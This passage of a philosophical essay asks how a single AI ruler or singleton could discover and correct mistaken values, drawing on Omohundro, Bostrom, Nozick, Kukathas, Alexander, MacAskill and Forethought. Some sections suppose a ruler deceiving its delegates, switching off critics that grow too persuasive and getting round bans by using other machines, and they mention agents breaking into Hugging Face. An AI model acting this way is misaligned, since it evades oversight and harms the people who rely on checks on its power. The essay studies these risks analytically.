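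Omohundro and Bostrom differ over whether a lone agent would remove its own inconsistencies. In Omohundro's example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis drives in circles. Among many agents, rivals profit from such faults until their owners correct them. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to remove even faults that nobody has exploited yet. Bostrom sees no general reason for this, because an agent that expects no clever rival may lose little by being inconsistent. Circular preferences waste fuel even without a rival. But if the ruler accepts that suffering is bad and ignores the suffering of its small minds, the inconsistency saves it resources and could last indefinitely.

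Spare time will not lead a ruler to examine its goals either. Bostrom describes an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and, after making them, keeps using resources to check the count. It might count them forever without asking whether they were worth making.

### Whether mixed values keep an agent open to correction

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) thinks real intelligence does not follow a single, well-defined set of goals, unlike the agents Omohundro and Bostrom mostly discuss. Animals and people steer by many separate signals, such as pain, taste, fear and social norms, which often conflict and never add up to one score. A hungry person eats freely, then remembers wanting to lose weight once less hungry. Heylighen calls this inconsistency "not a bug, but a feature", because a concern that is overruled now can guide behavior when circumstances change. For example,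 someone may approach something interesting despite being afraid, then act on that fear when a twig cracks.

If he is right, a ruler could have unified power without having unified values. Evidence of the small minds' suffering could strengthen a ruler's faint concern for them, even if it had many stronger concerns. In the reflection example, that faint concern would serve the same function as doubt.

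Heylighen also argues that an agent with only one goal could not be very intelligent, but a ruler could be brilliant and still have only one final value. His argument is that no mind can examine every possibility, so it needs values to decide what to ignore. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, which makes some 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. He expects an agent that judged every step only by its final goal to be paralysed. But chess programs have a single goal, winning, and they beat every human by learning which positions look promising. They need many rules of thumb about what is relevant, all of which are means to winning.

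Mixed values can also shift in either direction. Hunger and fear change what a person does without a reason that anyone could examine, and a ruler whose concerns rose and fell in this way might protect the small minds for a century and then stop. The ruler might also lose its weaker concerns when it writes out its goals. Omohundro expects a system whose makers buried its goals in complicated code to state them clearly before redesigning itself, so that later versions serve the same goals.

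Heylighen is hopeful about language models because they learn human values from human writing. Most authors stay within accepted norms, so he thinks a model will hardly ever suggest a monstrous plan. But a model that learns accepted norms also learns the mistakes that most authors share. One trained only on the literature of ancient Rome might treat slavery as normal. Learned values also don't reliably keep a model from using harmful means, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face had learned from human writing too.

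### A parliament inside one mind

A ruler that has several values, or doubts about which is right, needs a way to act that doesn't ignore all but the strongest. Bostrom (2009) proposed imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates, and called the idea a kind of metaphor. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops it in more detail. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the probability that the agent assigns to it, and the delegates bargain, trade votes and propose compromises before voting.

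In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives a 40 per cent chance to the view that only human welfare counts, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She gives 30 per cent to a view that also counts pigs but not clams, 10 per cent to one that counts all animals, and 20 per cent to a rule against eating pork. If she followed her most probable theory, she would order the pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order the clams, which are allowed by two views with a combined probability of 50 per cent. Newberry and Ord think a parliament would probably settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

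They favour a voting rule that gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Suppose that 90 of a ruler's 100 delegates give a score of 1 to using the small minds as before and 0 to a ban, while the other ten have the opposite scores. Without a deal, there is a 10 per cent chance of a ban, so the majority expects 0.9 and the minority 0.1. A reform that made the work painless might be worth 0.95 to the majority and 0.7 to the minority, so both sides would prefer it and it would pass. The majority would reject any reform worth less than 0.9 to it, so the minority's bargaining power matches its share of the seats.

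A lottery would sometimes choose an option that almost no delegates wanted. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest that the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, but that the option with the most votes wins. This works for imaginary delegates, because we can assume they believe in the lottery. A ruler that used real minds as delegates would have to deceive them about how it counts their votes, and a ruler able to do that could deceive them about other things too.

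Majority voting can also go in circles. Suppose three theories have a third of the delegates each and rank three policies as follows.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | A | B | C |
| Theory 2 | B | C | A |
| Theory 3 | C | A | B |

Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A ruler that compared the policies two at a time could replace A with C, C with B and B with A, like Omohundro's driver. Newberry and Ord note that settling every decision in one enormous bargain would solve the problem, but that nobody could work through it. They think some inconsistency is almost unavoidable in any method that stops an improbable theory with extreme claims, such as that killing an insect is as bad as killing a person, from dictating every decision.

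The parliament's most serious limit as a means of correction is that it takes the ruler's probabilities as given. If the ruler assigns no probability to the view that the small minds matter, that view has no delegates, and the other delegates have no reason to raise it. It can protect a minority view that the ruler already gives some probability, but a new view has to come from outside the parliament. Newberry and Ord also leave open when the parliament should meet again to repeal its earlier decisions.

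### Critics that depend on the ruler

The ruler could look for new objections by assigning copies of itself to argue against its policies. These copies could search where the original had no time to look, and might well find factual errors and contradictions. But copies tend to miss the same things, so a hundred may be little better than one. A copy told to defend the small minds would argue their case as the ruler imagines it, and if that case doesn't persuade the ruler, it probably wouldn't persuade the copy either.

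Critics with different values would be better at finding the ruler's errors, but they would also be more dangerous to it. If Omohundro is right, they would protect their own goals and seek resources to pursue them. Bostrom suggests that a singleton unsure of its stability might choose not to develop technologies that could threaten it. The ruler might see critics that can win an argument against its wishes as one of those technologies. The safe choice for the ruler is to build critics it can edit or switch off, and to do that to any critic that becomes too persuasive.

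A ban on the ruler switching off its critics might not hold. Omohundro thinks a capable agent treats any barrier to its goals as a problem to solve. If its makers gave it a revulsion against changing its own code, it might build another agent to make the change. He was writing about self-improvement, but a ruler forbidden to delete its critics could have another machine cut off their computing power. The critics would be safer if the ruler wanted them to exist for their own sake, because its tendency to preserve its goals would then protect them.

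### Test societies and real counterparts

Internal debate has limits even for a sincere ruler. Heylighen thinks reflection can correct mistakes and deepen understanding, but with diminishing returns unless the thinker also tests its ideas against the world. A ruler could test its values by founding many small societies with different starting values, isolating them from one another and observing how they develop.

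A single ruler could test its values by setting up isolated societies and watching how their values change. This would be a better experiment than history has provided, because the countries that abolished slavery read the same books and influenced one another. Suppose 100 such societies begin indifferent to the small minds living in them, and 40 come to protect those minds after long debate. A ruler that doubted its own values would learn that societies often abandon their indifference after reflection, but one that was certain of its values could conclude from the same result that values drift unless someone watches them closely. The experiment would also cause great suffering in the other 60 societies, which only a ruler already concerned for the small minds would count as a harm.

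Making a test society realistic is also hard. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) point out that anyone who tests an AI system on a simulated population has to ask whether real people would respond in the same way. They call current AI development "solipsistic" because it mostly trains systems as if the world did not react to them. They imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco when rival booking systems, each doing what its makers asked, reserve tables that nobody will use. Restaurants overbook in response, and hundreds of people cannot get dinner although tables stand empty.

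Trivedi and colleagues argue that better prediction would not solve this. A powerful new system creates unprecedented situations, so past data cannot show how others will respond. People may also change their behaviour if they know that a system is predicting it. The system therefore has to work out arrangements with others rather than simply calculate what they would accept. Similarly, a ruler that consults a simulated healer hears only what it expects a healer to say, whereas a real healer might raise something the ruler had never considered.

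Their argument is about AI systems that operate among people, institutions and other AI systems. A singleton whose parts all shared its goals would meet fewer surprises, and a failure to cooperate differs from a mistaken final value. They rely on examples, such as pricing programs that learned to keep prices high without agreeing to, and did not test their thesis on a superintelligence. Their argument applies best to a singleton that rules over many agents with aims of their own.

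They also consider the objection that many interacting systems may race, collude or reach deadlock, so one well-aligned system would be safer. They answer that if its alignment is subtly wrong, "there is no redundancy, no competitive pressure, and no distributed check". But the lack of competitive pressure also gives a single system time to reflect, so it could help the system correct its errors as well as hinder it. The lack of a check is a stronger objection, although independent systems provide one only if they do not share the fault.

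A single ruler may also weaken its own checks. Trivedi and colleagues imagine hospitals in which AI systems become standard for reading scans. Junior radiologists learn from the systems' annotations, and senior ones lose practice and catch fewer of the errors the systems miss. The systems then learn from the doctors' agreement. A ruler that educated the minds it consulted would create the same loop, and each generation's agreement would be weaker evidence that it was right. It could isolate some minds it had never taught, so that they kept their original values. It could then wake them from time to time to ask what they thought of its rule, but it would still decide when to wake them and whether to believe them.

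## A single ruler that protects dissent

A ruler that keeps critics for its own use can switch them off whenever it likes. It could instead set a few rules, use force only against those who break them, and otherwise let its subjects live, argue and leave as they please. Supporters of such a liberal singleton hope it would stop the wars and races that divided powers cannot, and still leave people as free to criticise as they are in an open society.

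Bostrom's version of a single ruler is a machine that guarantees security and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. Bostrom thinks people expect a world government to be rigid, meddling and eager to expand its powers because large human bureaucracies often are, but that a machine need not be. It could also stop any group from using a technological lead to harm the rest, and change which kinds of agent competition rewards. Bostrom suggests a good singleton might make up for its lack of foreign rivals by keeping an "internal ecology" of different societies. He gives the idea a single sentence, but political philosophers had already considered how such an ecology might work.

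### Communities under one roof

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined that anyone could create a world to live in and fill it with other people. Everyone in that world would have the same power, so if its creator made himself king, the others would soon leave for worlds of their own. A world would last only if none of its members could imagine another lasting world they would rather live in.

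Nozick thought the nearest real equivalent to creating worlds was founding communities under a minimal state, which protects people against violence, theft and fraud and does little else. A community could hold all property in common or ban alcohol, as long as its members had chosen to join. Bader explains in *The framework for utopia* that Nozick wanted to show such a state is inspiring as well as legitimate. Nozick's argument resembles Popper's case against blueprints. In a passage quoted in Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), Nozick calls it "enormously unlikely" that anyone could design the ideal society, even if there were one. He preferred to let people try many communities and abandon the ones they disliked.

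In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas is more tolerant than most liberals. He accepts that some communities would mistreat their members by liberal standards, as long as people may leave. People disagree in good faith about what justice requires, and a power strong enough to impose justice everywhere could also impose its mistakes everywhere. Kukathas therefore wants no single authority to control the archipelago of communities. The archipelago would be a singleton only in Bostrom's widest sense, which includes a shared code without a ruler.

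In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), published on Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an archipelago ruled by a central government called UniGov. A wizard discovers empty islands and offers a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Conservative Christians found one, as do admirers of unregulated capitalism and people who want to live in a place without doughnuts lying around. UniGov has an army, funded by all the communities, to stop them from invading one another. It also stops cross-border pollution, lets each community decide how much outside information to admit, and guarantees everyone the right to leave. It taxes people who move to a community for its good schools and leave before paying for them.

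Alexander does not think this is practical on Earth, because there is no empty land left. A civilization expanding into space would have plenty, at least until it had claimed every star within reach.

### Members who cannot want to leave

The right to leave lets people escape bad communities, and it should also push those communities to improve. Alexander expects factory owners to give in to unions once their workers can move to a communally owned factory nearby.

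He also doubts that the pressure is strong. Americans can move to Canada without much difficulty, or to any of fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, but hardly any do so for political reasons because they have homes, jobs and friends where they are. Minds that travel as data might move more readily, but a community of such minds could quickly replace everyone who left with copies of those who stayed. Leaving would then make the community more uniform and remove the members most likely to correct it.

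UniGov takes the most care to protect children's freedom to leave. Any child can walk into a UniGov embassy and get free transport elsewhere, and the army punishes any community that tries to prevent this. UniGov also requires every child to take a class, taught by one of its representatives, about the other communities and how to reach them. Nozick had seen the same need, because some communities would try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

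A community could build minds that are unable to want to leave. Classes about other communities would not attract them, and none of them would go to the embassy. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Ramsahoye (2026) expects AI to make this possible, because a state could manufacture members whose values fit it from the start. Nozick noticed a similar loophole in his thought experiment, where a creator might specify inhabitants who most want to live in his world, and he closed it by forbidding such descriptions. A real enforcer would have to find these minds and prove what their makers had done.

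The enforcer could not ban attachment to home, which nearly every community encourages. It could require that a mind be able to understand other ways of life and to prefer one if it had reason to. To test this, it might educate copies of a mind in many places and see whether any chose not to return home. If every copy returned, the mind's design would look suspicious, although an excellent home could produce the same result. The enforcer would also need to inspect how every community makes its young, so it could not remain nearly invisible.

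### Communities that refuse to listen

UniGov protects communities from unwanted speech as well as from armies. No community may broadcast to another that does not wish to hear it. Alexander argues that people's surroundings influence their choices, and that those who want to live without such influences should be able to. More people smoke where there are cigarette billboards, for example, even though the billboards rob nobody.

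Suppose the scholar and the healer each start a community. The healer has strong new evidence about what the small minds suffer, but the scholar's community refuses all messages from outside. Under UniGov's rule the healer must stay silent, so the error persists even though no one breaks the law.

If every community must admit every message, one culture could absorb all the others, because advanced AI might let someone design ideas that spread by exploiting weaknesses in their hearers. Barriers against such a takeover also trap members, suppress dissent and block the learning that comes from meeting other views. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote the part of Ramsahoye's paper on this subject, calls this dilemma the symmetry problem. He thinks a good arrangement depends on filters that stop manipulation and let other messages through, but he leaves open whether anyone can build them.

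A rule could protect listeners instead of speakers. A community could keep unwanted broadcasts out of its public places, but it could not stop a member from hearing the healer if they asked to. Dieters could keep doughnuts off their streets, and a curious researcher in the scholar's community could still read the evidence. The rule would not help a member who never thought to ask.

Alexander's compulsory class would reach that member, because UniGov could put the evidence in the lessons. But UniGov also decides what counts as the "basic non-brainwashed view of the world" that the class presents. If its officials never think about the small minds, the class will leave them out in every community in the archipelago, however much the communities differ. Letting rival communities each write some of the lessons would reduce this risk, except where they all neglect the same thing.

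### Victims missing from the list

Liberals prohibit few things so that people who disagree about how to live, such as Catholics and Protestants, can live together in peace. Alexander distinguishes a strict harm principle, under which government punishes little besides violence and theft, from a loose one that also covers indirect damage to society. Under the loose principle, any group can call what it dislikes a harm and try to ban it, so groups resume their old struggles for control.

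Suppose the scholar's community experiments on its own small minds. It attacks no neighbour, pollutes no shared space and lets any researcher leave. The small minds do not ask to leave, perhaps because nobody gave them the ability. Even under the strict principle, the experiments count as violence only if the principle protects the small minds, and the scholar and the healer disagree about whether it does. The enforcer has to take a side, because leaving the small minds unprotected decides the matter in the scholar's favour.

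Peace then benefits the scholar. A liberal singleton forbids one community to attack another, so it would have stopped the French troops who restored slavery in Guadeloupe, but also the British warships that made Brazil give up the slave trade. The healer can argue with the scholar, pay it or take in its deserters, but can use force only if it gets the list changed.

Ramsahoye would allow the enforcer to intervene, without violence, against a community that denies its members the right to leave. That helps captives who want to leave, but someone also has to propose a rule about how others may treat minds that cannot form so complex a desire.

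### Changing the rules without losing them

If the list contains the error, no rival power can point this out or overrule the enforcer. The error has to be corrected through whatever procedure the singleton has for changing its own rules. An easy procedure would let the healer's reform pass quickly, but it would also let a hostile majority abolish free speech.

In a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper argued that a society with unlimited tolerance will let the intolerant destroy it, which he called the paradox of tolerance. He thought suppressing intolerant opinions would be most unwise as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check. But he claimed a right to use force against people who refuse argument, forbid their followers to listen to it and teach them to answer it with fists or pistols.

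Popper's test concerns how a movement treats argument, so it would permit a party that campaigned openly to repeal the small minds' protection. It would count against a community that edited its members until no argument could move them. But the enforcer would be tempted to classify its most stubborn critics as unwilling to listen to reason. A separate court should therefore apply the test, although this would work only if the enforcer obeyed the court.

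Enemies of tolerance can exploit an amendment procedure, as happened in Germany. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws on its own, by the two-thirds majority that the constitution required for amendments. The police had already arrested many of the Communist members or forced them into hiding, so the vote was legal mainly in form. West Germany's 1949 constitution barred any amendment that would affect its protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy.

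Entrenchment can protect worse things too. The United States constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves.

Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions since 1789 in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), and estimated that half of them last no more than about 19 years. Constitutions tended to last longer if they were easier to amend, were more detailed, or had involved more groups in their drafting. A rigid constitution gives people who want a change a reason to replace the whole document. But an easily amended constitution may survive with very different contents. The evidence also comes from states whose citizens could overthrow their governments. Nobody could overthrow a singleton with an overwhelming army, so a rigid list of rules might last as long as the army did.

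A simple model shows what the singleton gains and loses by making amendment hard. Suppose that a rule is either right or wrong. In each century the singleton replaces a wrong rule with a right one with probability a, and a right rule with a wrong one with probability b. In the long run, the rule is right for this fraction of the time:

a / (a + b).

| Amendment | a | b | Time the rule is right | Average wait to fix an error |
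|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 10% | 67% | 500 years |
| Hard | 2% | 0.2% | 91% | 5,000 years |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | always or never | for ever |

The hard procedure does better in the long run because it blocks 98 per cent of the bad changes and only 90 per cent of the good ones. If it blocked 90 per cent of both, the rule would be right just as often as under the easy procedure, but each mistake would last ten times as long. A wait of 5,000 years may seem short to a civilization that expects to last millions of years, but not to the small minds who live and die during it.

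Whether a demanding procedure blocks more bad changes than good ones depends on who votes. If most voters judge a question well, a two-thirds rule will stop more mistakes than reforms. If nearly all of them share a blind spot, a reform that corrects it starts with few supporters, and the rule delays it longer than a simple majority would. Protection for the small minds would be such a reform.

One answer is to make the rules that let people criticise, leave and vote very hard to change, and the rules about taxes, pollution and the treatment of minds easier to change. The first group needs more protection because critics could still object if the singleton had wrongly entrenched free speech, but might be unable to object if free speech had been wrongly abolished. Even these rules should be amendable, since whoever wrote them may have defined "speech" or "member" in a way that excludes a kind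 of mind they never imagined.

### Postponing the decision

A civilization could try to keep its options open while it learned more, instead of settling these rules for good. In *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill uses the title term for a society that is on track for a near-best future without knowing what that future will be. More precisely, the society's prospects should be worth at least half as much as a guarantee of the best outcome it could feasibly reach. He compares such a society to lost travellers who climb to higher ground to look around before they choose a direction.

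MacAskill suggests that such a society might need things that are useful whatever it ends up wanting, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. It might also need things that help it choose a direction, such as people who reflect on their values, and debates that better arguments tend to win. Like Popper, he rejects utopian blueprints, but he thinks Popper's method of fixing one urgent problem at a time is not enough, because superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once. People would need some idea of direction to decide, for instance, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom.

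In a footnote to *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the newsletter version of the essay, MacAskill treats Nozick's framework and Alexander's Archipelago as possible viatopias. He adds his own "morally exploratory world", in which people's free choices would lead the best societies to win out over time. This process should work fairly well for the people who choose, but a society that offers them comfortable lives at the small minds' expense could also win out.

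He wants viatopia to keep many futures possible and to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. These aims conflict only if the stable part includes more than the procedures for choosing among those futures. A reader of the newsletter wondered whether a society should always remain provisional, to avoid settling on a vision that only seemed excellent at the time.

The best-known proposal for a provisional period is the "long reflection", which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted. Humanity would first reduce the risk of catastrophe to a very low level, then spend a long time working out what is valuable, and only afterwards do anything ambitious and irreversible, such as settling the galaxy. Early estimates of the reflection's length ranged from centuries to a million years. Ord hoped it would require only the few binding international rules needed to prevent one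 or two countries from endangering everyone, without a world government that made all countries alike.

Robin Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, argues that a few rules could not prevent irreversible change for centuries. He considers such change ordinary, because millions of small local choices influence one another and within decades add up to changes that a society could undo only with enormous difficulty, if at all. To prevent this, somebody would have to control far more of life than is necessary to stop a nuclear war or a pandemic. Hanson thinks this would amount to world government.

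He also expects people to grow used to a static world of debate during the pause, and many to come to think it ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, small groups could keep it going for ever. If 100 groups must all agree, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance of unanimity is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* adds that restrictions on physical progress could weaken people's reasoning, and with it their ability to make moral progress.

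Hanson's objection is strong against a ban on all irreversible change. A liberal singleton might ban only a few irreversible acts, such as claiming distant galaxies or making minds that cannot reconsider their values, and let fashions, technologies and customs change freely. Those changes would still alter what people wanted, so the civilization could not hold its values still while it examined them. It might not need to, if the aim is to keep mistakes correctable. A two-thirds majority could lift the ban, so no small group could keep it in place.

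The pause might also be short. MacAskill now thinks that superintelligence could supply so much thought that reflection need not take long. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, reports that people in the field take seriously the idea that it could take weeks or months. Torges thinks this confuses learning with coming to hold new values. AI can greatly speed up learning facts and arguments, but telling people what they would value after years of reflection does not make them value it. If an AI told him that with enough thought he would come to prize a particular crystalline structure, he would still not care about crystals. He would have to live through the change, which people do at the speed of a human life.

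Artificial minds may not be limited to that speed. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human could have fifty years of experience in about eighteen days. But some experiences that change a mind, such as keeping a promise for decades or watching a policy fail, can happen only as fast as other people and the physical world move. The argument also suggests that the scholar would not become kind by reading an accurate forecast of its kinder self.

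### An AI project as the first world government

People may write the rules of a liberal singleton without realizing it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues that the first project to build AGI could turn into a world government without anyone planning it. The project has to decide what its AI will obey, and the most obvious choice is a written constitution, with the project's governing board deciding unclear cases and making amendments. If the AI then improves itself very quickly, the board would control systems far more capable than anyone else's. It could automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed, stop rivals from building similar systems and claim the resources of space.

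This depends on the improvement being fast, sustained and concentrated in one project, and MacAskill and Hadshar say nobody knows whether it will be. Other countries could also threaten war or withhold parts for making chips unless they got access. MacAskill and Hadshar describe their recommendations as weakly held, and as reasons for certain arrangements rather than a complete case for them.

They prefer governments to run the project, since companies have no experience of governing and a company's AI might answer to one chief executive. They prefer several governments to one, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. They think a world democracy would be better still in some respects, but doubt that the United States would accept it. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good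 way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join such a project.

MacAskill and Hadshar add that a coalition of democracies would already provide most of the moral diversity available. A coalition of 800 million people, for example, would represent 800 million times as many people as a single ruler, and including all 8 billion people in the world would multiply that number by only ten. But people who share a culture share mistakes. By the effective-number formula, if the correlation between voters' errors is 0.1, the whole coalition is equivalent to about 10 independent judges. If including the rest of the world cut the correlation to 0.05, the number would rise to about 20, so the rest of the world would add about as many independent judges as the coalition had. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that neither electorate would include animals, digital minds or future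 people, who make up most of those affected. The small minds would have no vote under any of these plans.

For votes within the coalition, they reject one person, one vote, because a country could take control by multiplying its population, for instance with digital citizens. They also reject one country, one vote, because each person in about a hundred smaller countries would have at least a hundred times as much power as an American. Instead, they would give each country a fixed share of the votes, set roughly in proportion to its size at the start. They admit that the shares could become very unfair as populations changed. Fixed shares also preserve the founders' mixture of opinions, so a movement that won over most of the world's new minds might gain no votes.

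MacAskill and Hadshar would therefore make the arrangement temporary. The members would agree in advance to renegotiate it after some years, when far better AI could help them think about it. Intelsat is a precedent. Governments founded it in 1964 to run communications satellites under interim agreements, which they replaced with permanent ones in 1973. Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, partly to discourage them from stealing the AI or attacking the project.

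No member of Intelsat could have used its satellites to conquer the others. But an AI project might have overwhelming power by the time its interim period ended, and members that liked the interim arrangement could refuse to end it. To prevent this, the founders could write the expiry date into the AI's constitution, so that the systems stopped obeying the old board on that date. But if the members had not agreed on a new board by then, nothing would be left to enforce the peace, and any member that expected to win the struggle that followed would have a reason to block an agreement. The founders could reduce that danger by having the AI continue only a few basic functions after the deadline, such as preventing attacks and protecting speech, until the members agreed on a new board.

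## How many independent powers would be best

MacAskill and Hadshar argued that a coalition of democracies would contain most of the moral diversity available, but they did not work out how much diversity a civilization needs. Forethought's essay *The value of moral diversity* (14 April 2026) estimates that between 10,000 and 1,000,000 "powerholders" would give the best chance of a near-best future, if they differ from one another about as much as two randomly selected living people do.

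A powerholder is someone with a share in deciding how the future goes. If one country came to dominate the world, its citizens might all be powerholders, so the estimate does not mean that the world should have 10,000 sovereign states. The estimate leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the tendency of power grabs to put worse people in charge. Forethought suspects that counting these would raise the best number above its range.

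### Rare agents with the right values

In the first of the essay's four models, an auction distributes the resources of space among the powerholders. Most bidders are "easygoers", who want a pleasant Milky Way and care little about anything farther off. A few are "bodhisattvas", a Buddhist term for people who devote themselves to the good of others. They want to fill as much of the universe as possible with many kinds of flourishing beings, which the model takes to be the right goal. A few others are "rivals", who want distant galaxies for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves. The easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide the cheap distant ones. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the value of the future, as a share of the maximum, is

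B / (B + R).

Suppose that each type makes up 1 in 10,000 people. A group of 100 powerholders will probably contain neither type, and the expected value is about 1 per cent of the maximum. With 10,000 powerholders, the expected value is about 43 per cent. It then levels off at 50 per cent, because adding more people of both types does not change how they divide the galaxies.

Nobody knows how common bodhisattvas are, so Forethought estimates the rate by multiplying three guesses. Between 0.1 and 50 per cent of people would be committed enough to doing good, 10 to 50 per cent of those would reflect in the right way, and 1 to 100 per cent of those would have started from the right intuitions. The product lies between 1 in 4 and 1 in a million. Because the rate is so uncertain, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders brings a roughly equal gain, until there are somewhere between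 100,000 and 1,000,000 of them, if rivals are about as rare as bodhisattvas.

Having more powerholders helps here only because a single bodhisattva can achieve a great deal when hardly anyone else wants the distant galaxies. If each powerholder instead controlled an equal share of everything, the expected share held by bodhisattvas would be the same however many powerholders there were. One randomly chosen ruler would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a bodhisattva who controlled everything, while a million powerholders would include about 100 bodhisattvas who together controlled 1 part in 10,000. The single ruler would be a much bigger gamble, though. Forethought accepts that if more than a tenth of powerholders are rivals for the distant galaxies, a few bodhisattvas add little.

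A bodhisattva who cared about the small minds could buy galaxies and make sure none suffered there, and could protect some of the rest through moral trade.

### Goods that everyone values slightly

Many agents may also share a weak concern that none would act on alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, explains how an agreement among many agents can make such a concern effective. Suppose a million successors own a galaxy each, and each cares a thousandth as much about relieving the small minds as about its own projects. Acting alone, each spends its whole galaxy on its projects. If all agreed to spend everything on relief, each would give up one galaxy's worth of projects and get a million galaxies' worth of relief, which it would value a thousand times as much.

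If an agent values a unit of the shared good at m times a unit of its private good, the bargain is worthwhile once there are at least 1/m participants. Forethought guesses that m lies between one in a million and 1, so extra powerholders help up to about a million. But if the successors give the small minds' suffering no weight, m is zero and they won't agree to relieve it, however many there are.

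Each successor would do better still if the others contributed and it did not. Governments deal with this by collecting taxes, and Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor found it surprisingly hard to design voluntary contracts that would work as well. An advanced mind could even edit itself to stop caring about the shared good so that it would not have to contribute. They therefore recommend spreading power widely under a government that can tax, and they warn against a world of millions of independent polities. Their argument supports a singleton with many voters more than a plural order.

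Spreading power can also reduce spending on shared goods if private wants have a limit. Suppose a civilization has 100 units of resources and each agent wants only 10 for itself. A single ruler spends 10 on itself and 90 on the shared good. Ten agents with 10 units each spend everything on themselves, and they would refuse to pool their resources if each valued a unit of the shared good at less than a tenth of a unit of its own. People today often give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes whatever the price, and if successors did the same, neither the number of agents nor coordination between them would change how much went to shared goods.

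Agents may also prefer a narrower bargain. For example, a billion nationalists who value a benefit to their nation 100 times as much as a benefit to everyone gain more by cooperating with one another than by joining a bargain among all 10 billion people. Successors might likewise pool their resources for minds like their own and leave out small minds.

The number of powerholders would matter much less if they accepted "evidential cooperation in large worlds", the idea that an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents choose elsewhere in a very large universe, including in places it can never affect. A dictator who accepted this could treat funding a shared good as evidence that vast numbers of others were funding it too. Nobody would gain by free-riding, since holding back would be evidence that the others were holding back. This would work only if the ruler accepted a disputed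 decision theory and believed that distant agents decide much as it does.

### Equals who disagree

The third model is the only one in which people find out that their values are mistaken. A dictator who takes power in a coup may have only dependents around him, who will not argue hard against his beliefs, while another powerholder is independent enough to do so. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from moving from one powerholder to between 10 and 100, or from one ideologically uniform group to several. A coup by an AI company together with government officials would be better in this respect than a coup by either alone.

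The benefit disappears if powerholders talk only with their own friends and flattering AIs. Constant contact could also erase the disagreements, as it usually did among the AI models in the debate experiments.

Having more powers makes it more likely that one of them will champion an unusual value. The philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen make a similar case in a draft paper described in the blog post *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026). They think society benefits when some people develop unusual moral visions because, although most are mistaken, a few turn out to be advances. In Forethought's version, a champion uses its own AI systems to build the strongest case for a value that the others have overlooked. People without power could do this in principle, but they may lack the computing resources, or those in power may not take them seriously.

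Champions would matter less if at least one powerholder were a "superreflector", one that instructs its AIs to make the best case for every known human value system and to invent millions more. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 powerholders would do this, so adding powerholders helps until there are about 10,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, 100 powerholders would have about a 10 per cent chance of including a superreflector, and 10,000 would almost certainly include one.

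That figure depends on how rarely people are curious about their own mistakes. If the makers of an AI ruler could build in that curiosity, one ruler would be enough to produce the arguments, though it might still need others to notice when it had dismissed a good argument.

### Destroyers and the best number

The fourth model concerns the harm that a single agent, a "destroyer", could do. A destroyer might start a race for space that uses up most of the resources the racers gain, or set off a catastrophe such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people would be destroyers. It adds them to the auction model and assumes that a single destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero. Adding powerholders then helps up to about 10,000 and does harm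 beyond that. Forethought gives this model less weight than the others because it thinks other powers would probably see the danger coming. They could, for example, refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable commitment.

A simpler formula, which is not Forethought's, brings out how the two effects balance. Leave out the rivals, and suppose that the future has full value if there is at least one good agent and no destroyer, and no value otherwise. Good agents occur at rate p and destroyers at rate d, and there are N powerholders. The chance that at least one is good is about 1 − e<sup>−pN</sup>, and the chance that none is a destroyer is about e<sup>−dN</sup>, so the expected value is about

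(1 − e<sup>−pN</sup>) × e<sup>−dN</sup>.

Each extra powerholder raises the first factor by a proportion that shrinks as N grows, and lowers the second by a proportion that stays the same. The two effects cancel when e<sup>−pN</sup> = d / (p + d), which gives the best number:

N = (1/p) ln((p + d) / d).

If 1 in 10,000 people is a good agent and 1 in a million is a destroyer, the best number of independent powers is about 46,000. In the table, the rate of good agents stays at 1 in 10,000 while the rate of destroyers varies.

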